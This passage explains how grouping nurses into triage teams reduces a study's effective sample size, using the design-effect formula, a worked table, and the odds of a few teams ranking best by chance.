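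design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each team, and ρ (rho) measures how alike teammates' results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' results to 1 if all teammates get the same result. The table assumes ρ is 0.1.

| Nurses | Teams | Design effect | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 teams of 10 | 1.9 | 21 independent nurses |
| 40 | 8 teams of 5 | 1.4 | 29 independent nurses |
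| 80 | 4 teams of 20 | 2.9 | 28 independent nurses |

Doubling the number of nurses in four teams helps about as much as splitting the original 40 into eight teams. However many nurses join the four teams, they can never provide more information than 40 independent nurses would (4 ÷ 0.1).

Having only four teams also makes it hard to rule out luck. There are six ways to choose two teams out of four, so if the questions made no difference, the two teams that asked them would still come out as the best two about one time in six. With eight teams, four in each group, the four that asked the questions would come out as the best four by luck only one time in 70. A hospital with four triage teams should look for partner hospitals, ideally ones that use the same tool, because they could share the test letters as well.
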